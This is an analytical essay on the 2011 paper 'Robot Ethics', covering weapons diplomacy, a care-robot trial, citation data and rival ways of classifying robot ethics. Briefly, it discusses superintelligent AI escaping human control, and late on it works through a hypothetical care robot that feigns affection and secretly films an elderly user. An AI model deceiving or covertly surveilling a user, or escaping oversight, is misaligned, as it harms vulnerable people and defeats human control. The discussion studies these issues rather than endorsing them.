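Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By 2019 they had agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026, and in December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more consultations, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. The Convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Campaigners against landmines had the same trouble with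 the Convention in the 1990s and got their treaty through negotiations outside it.

### The effects of care robots

Lin, Abney and Bekey wrote that little was known about how care robots affect the people who live with them. Researchers have since learned a fair amount, particularly about Paro, a robotic seal. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. The researchers randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. Residents in the first group spent 15 minutes with Paro three times a week for ten weeks, those in the second had the same seal with its robotic features turned off, and those in the third received their usual care.

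Residents given Paro showed more pleasure than those receiving usual care, and less agitation in video recordings. On a standard scale of agitation, however, the three groups did not differ. Residents looked at and talked to the working robot more, but it had no other clear advantage over the same seal switched off. Without the switched-off group, the researchers might have credited the robotics with benefits that came from having something furry to hold.

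This is much better evidence than anything available in 2011, but it addresses a fairly narrow question. Ten weeks of short sessions in a care home cannot show what happens to a woman who lives alone with a robot for five years, or whether her daughter visits less. On those questions, Lin, Abney and Bekey's judgement still seems about right.

### The decision to leave out superintelligence

Lin, Abney and Bekey decided not to discuss superintelligent machines, which would be far more intelligent than people and might escape human control. They called such scenarios "highly speculative" and a distraction from more urgent issues.

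This was a reasonable choice in 2011. The paper was only eight pages long, and engineers were still worrying about whether a robot could tell a gun from an ice-cream cone. *Bringing Ethics into the Design and Use of Robots*, a survey by Łichocki, Kahn and Billard from spring 2011, also declined to discuss robots "capable of annihilating mankind" and referred readers elsewhere.

But Łichocki and colleagues also left out robot rights, while Lin, Abney and Bekey kept them in. Rights for machines do not seem to have been less speculative in 2011 than machines that escape control. Leaving out loss of control also fits badly with the policy-vacuum argument. If a law can take 18 years, work should start first on problems that would be very serious and leave little time to react. A low probability might still justify the omission, but Lin, Abney and Bekey would have needed to argue for that.

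"Robot Ethics: Mapping the Issues for a Mechanized World" set aside the question of whether superintelligence would be catastrophic as "highly speculative," but the question soon entered mainstream debate. Crowe, in the trade publication The Robot Report, quotes Stephen Hawking's warning that AI "could spell the end of the human race" and notes that Elon Musk called AI the biggest existential threat in October 2014. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Britain set up a government institute that year to test advanced AI for dangerous abilities. As Gates observed, AI outran most predictions while robots lagged, so the paper set aside the part of its subject that was about to advance fastest. This doesn't prove that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but by 2026 being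 speculative was no longer a good enough reason to skip the question.

Some researchers still defend a similar position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own, as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They also worry that one proposed remedy, keeping powerful AI in a few hands, could make society more fragile. Their argument is stronger than the one from 2011 because it gives reasons to expect slow change instead of just pointing to the lack of evidence.

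The claim about distraction is easier to test. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. The experiments did not test whether the two topics compete for research funding or journal space, and Lin, Abney and Bekey did have to choose what to cover in eight pages.

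## Citations, uses and competing classifications

### Downloads and citation counts

On 7 July 2011, the article ranked fifth on the most-downloaded list of *Artificial Intelligence*, one place above the computer poker survey from the same issue. It was the only entry about ethics. The ranking is evidence of early curiosity but not of lasting use, because the list gives no download numbers and seven of its ten papers came out in 2011. Readers could also get the article free, at least in February, when Lin linked to it on his blog.

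Citations are a better guide to lasting use, though the totals vary a lot. *Roboethics* (Tyagi and Bhatnagar, 2023), a statistical review of the field's publications, lists 89 citations for the article, based on the Dimensions database. SciSpace, a website that compiles research papers, showed 190 on 9 June 2026.

Part of the gap is due to the later date, but databases also differ in what they cover. Rankless, which profiles researchers using the open index OpenAlex, warns of incomplete records, confusion between authors, uneven coverage of journals and slow updates. It also leaves out citations from papers that nobody has cited. By that count, Lin has 300 citations for 16 papers.

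SciSpace has visible errors. It gives Abney 202 citations in total, although two works on the same page have 190 and 117, which add up to 307. The work with 117 is Matthias Scheutz's chapter on emotional bonds with social robots in the MIT Press volume, but SciSpace credits it to the volume's three editors. The figure of 190 is therefore only approximate, and subtracting 89 from it would not be a reliable measure of how fast citations have grown.

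Tyagi and Bhatnagar started with 1,405 documents from 2005 to 2021 and kept 567 that they judged relevant to robot ethics. The most cited, a 2018 paper on service robots in business, had 405 citations, and Ronald Arkin's book on governing lethal robots had 253. The article by Lin, Abney and Bekey had 89, a respectable number for a short survey.

They then looked at which works the 567 documents cite. Twenty-two works reached their threshold of 20 citations, among them Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*, Robert Sparrow's "Killer Robots" and a paper by Amanda and Noel Sharkey on robot care for the elderly. The Lin article did not, which implies that at least 70 of its 89 citations came from outside these documents. The software may have missed a few citations, because the same reference can be written in different ways, but probably not enough to affect this conclusion.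 Most of the people citing the article seem to have been working outside robot ethics, or at its edges, and may have wanted a single reference for the whole subject.

### Two works with the same three names

Anyone counting citations also has to separate the article from the MIT Press volume, since "Lin, Abney and Bekey (2011)" could refer to either. Both have the same three names on them and a title that begins "Robot Ethics". The article is from April 2011. SciSpace dates the volume to 9 December 2011, a library catalogue dates it to 2012, and some authors cite it as 2014.

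Yigit, Kose and Sengoz (2018), in *Robotics Rights and Ethics Rules*, cite "Lin, Abney & Bekey, 2014" when they divide ethics into metaethics, normative ethics and applied ethics. Their reference list shows that they mean the volume, which has a chapter on ethical theory and metaethics. The article is not an introduction to moral philosophy, and counting this as a citation of it would wrongly suggest that readers use it as one.

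In other cases the reference list doesn't show which work is meant. Tyagi and Bhatnagar cite the 2011 article correctly once, but they also cite "Lin, Abney & Bekkey, 2014" on robots in warfare, and their list has no entry for that year. They probably mean the volume again, though the Navy report, which they do list, would fit the subject better. A Persian-language index wrongly lists Leslie Greengard as a fourth author of the 2011 article.

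Book reviews call for the same caution, because a reviewer who praises the volume is praising a collection of essays mostly by other people and may never have read the article.

### A survey of the American literature

The article also appears in *Ethics and Governance of AI and Robotics* (Bavitz and Holland, 2019), a survey of American work on AI and robot ethics. Working at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Bavitz and Holland prepared it for SIENNA, a European project on the ethics of genomics, human enhancement and human-machine interaction.

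They searched Google Scholar for "artificial intelligence ethics United States", which returned 205,000 results, and went through the first ten pages. They found 29 articles that seemed to qualify, listed 19 and selected seven as the most relevant. In a parallel search on robots, they found 30 candidates, listed 27 and selected nine.

"Robot Ethics" is number five on the AI list, despite its title. Bavitz and Holland kept the order in which Google Scholar had returned the results, so the article's position does not reflect their view of its quality. It is not among the seven works they selected, but this is also little evidence of its quality, because they wanted to cover as wide a range of topics as possible. They included a commentary on screening for diabetic eye disease for this reason. They also selected a general survey, Ryan Calo's 2017 overview of AI policy, which they called essential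 for understanding where American thinking was likely to go. They explain why they chose each work but not why they left out the others.

Bavitz and Holland were surprised by how much of the literature was about military drones and autonomous weapons. Judging by the titles, 17 of the 27 works on the robotics list are about war, including Lin and colleagues' own *Robots in War*. The proportion is partly deliberate, since Bavitz and Holland wanted the long list to show how common the subject was. The 2011 article looks unusual on the list because its questions are mostly civilian.

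### What authors take from the article

Authors who cite the article may have adopted its three areas, borrowed its definition of a robot, or only wanted a reference for the term "robot ethics". Tyagi and Bhatnagar cite it to support one claim, that scholars are concerned about robot slavery and the public and private law connected with it. They neither use nor criticise the definition or the three areas. They sort the literature into themes with software that groups documents by shared references.

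That grouping puts "Robot Ethics" with papers on robot rights, sex robots, trust and the law of robots, rather than with papers on governance or building moral competence into machines. This seems right, because Lin, Abney and Bekey write much more about what people may do with robots than about how to program a robot to behave well. But the article's link score is only 7, compared with 26 for the best-connected paper in the group, so it shares few references with the others.

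*Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) discusses whether social robots deceive people, a question Lin, Abney and Bekey had also asked, but its 85 references do not include the 2011 article. They do include a chapter from *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a 2017 collection that Lin and Abney co-edited. By 2025, an author who wanted to cite this group had newer and longer works to choose from.

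These cases show why a citation total is poor evidence that anyone has adopted the article's classification, though they are too few to establish how the other hundred or more citing authors use the article.

### Other ways to sort the questions

Several other authors have classified the same issues. In a 2008 handbook chapter, Gianmarco Veruggio, the Italian roboticist who coined the word "roboethics", and Fiorella Operto sorted them by field of application, including industrial robots, service robots, health care, military robots and entertainment. The chapter came out three years before "Robot Ethics", so it was not based on the three areas. It was also better known among specialists. The chapter and Veruggio's earlier "roadmap" both passed Tyagi and Bhatnagar's threshold, with 44 and 41 citations. Bekey co-wrote the chapter's 2016 edition, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two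 approaches.

In a 2015 literature review, Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est also sorted robots into five areas of use: the home, health care, traffic, the police and the army.

In a 2019 article, the philosopher John Tasioulas used five headings whose initials spell FIRST: functionality, inherent significance, rights and responsibilities, side-effects, and threats. Functionality concerns whether a machine does a worthwhile job well. Inherent significance concerns whether it matters in itself that a machine does the job, even if the results are just as good. Replacing a court's judges with accurate software would raise this question.

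Vincent Müller's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, covers AI as well as robots. He separates issues about AI systems as objects (tools that people make and use) from issues about them as subjects, which concern how the systems themselves should behave. He puts privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias, human-robot interaction and employment under objects.

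Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, sort ethical issues by the value at stake. They searched four databases for work on social robots in health care, education and private homes. Removing duplicates and poor matches left 734 records, of which they kept 43. From these they drew a first list of values, such as autonomy, privacy, honour and truth, and revised it with two groups of ethicists. All 43 publications had authors in North America or Western Europe, so the list may not suit robots in Japan or Korea. Their rules also excluded literature reviews and surveys, so "Robot Ethics" could not have been one of the 43, however influential it was.

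Several of these lists overlap with the three areas, but that does not show that their authors borrowed from Lin, Abney and Bekey. Privacy is an obvious concern with robots in homes, as are effects on jobs with robots in factories, so different writers could identify both independently.

### A robot that deceives its user

One case can show how much the choice of headings matters. Suppose an elderly woman who lives alone has a care robot that tells her each evening that it missed her. The robot also closes its eyes while she undresses, but keeps filming her through a camera in its chest. Berzuk and colleagues mention this second trick as a real possibility, because a robot's cameras need not be in its eyes.

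| Classification | Where the robot belongs | Easy to see | Hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, Abney and Bekey: three areas | The false affection under social impact, the camera under law and ethics | Nothing has malfunctioned | The same design produces both deceptions |
| Veruggio and Operto: fields of application | Service robots or health care | Her frailty and isolation | A toy or a shop assistant could use the same tricks |
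| Royakkers and van Est: five domains | Home or health care | Which existing rules and professions are involved | What the deception has in common with one in a police robot |
| Tasioulas: five headings | Functionality and inherent significance | The lie may help the robot do its job | Who gains from the recordings |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: objects and subjects | Privacy, manipulation and human-robot interaction, all under objects | People designed the deception | A lie that the robot composed itself |
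| Abbo and colleagues: values | Empowerment, honour and truth | Lying, posing as a person and hiding the monitoring are separate wrongs | Who has to put it right |

Sorting by application is the most practical method for a care home manager, who has to deal with everything robots do in one building. It is less useful to a legislator who wants a general rule about deception, because they would have to assemble it from the chapters on homes, hospitals, toys and shops. The three areas apply to any robot, but they do not highlight differences between users, such as the fact that a lonely woman of 85 is easier to deceive than a bored customer.

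If the woman sleeps better because the robot says it missed her, the deception helps the robot do its job. An engineer who considered only functionality, one of Tasioulas's headings, might keep it. The objection has to come under another of his headings, inherent significance, and rests on the idea that affection is worth having only if someone feels it. Lin, Abney and Bekey raise a similar question when they ask whether there is anything essential to human companionship, but they ask it alongside questions about jobs and electronic waste.

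Berzuk and colleagues argue that knowing the robot cannot miss anyone may not protect the woman, even if it means that the robot has not deceived her. They describe an experiment in which participants could stop a dull task whenever they liked, but a robot urged them to continue. Almost half kept obeying it, even though many thought it was broken or mistaken. In another experiment, people helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when it adapted its script to their cultural background.

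These results need some caution because Berzuk and colleagues concede that researchers often stage such studies to produce an exaggerated effect. They also call social robots "fundamentally deceptive" while accepting that people do not simply mistake them for living things. A film can make people cry without deceiving anyone, so when people react to a robot despite knowing full well what it is, the effect is better described as manipulation. Müller's scheme has a heading for manipulation, where the informed user clearly belongs. She is easy to overlook under the three areas, because the question there is about deception and she has not been deceived.

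Lin, Abney and Bekey discuss the deceptive face and voice under social impact, which also understates the legal side of the problem. Berzuk and colleagues, three of whom are in a law faculty, treat them as a problem of informed consent. Contract law requires both sides to understand what they are agreeing to. Courts usually presume that people who deal face to face know whom they are dealing with, but a robot with a face undermines that presumption. Canadian law also makes bars partly responsible for customers they helped to get drunk, because the bars profit from drinks that weaken the customers' judgement. A company that profits from the woman's attachment to its robot might owe her a similar duty.

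Müller's division has its own difficulty, because the same sentence spoken to the woman can fall under objects or subjects depending on what produced it. If a programmer wrote the line about missing her, the robot is an object and the programmer's employer is to blame. If a language model in the robot generated it, nobody chose the words, and the question of how the robot ought to behave belongs under subjects. Lin, Abney and Bekey would put both cases under social impact, which helps anyone studying the effect on her but not a court deciding who is responsible.
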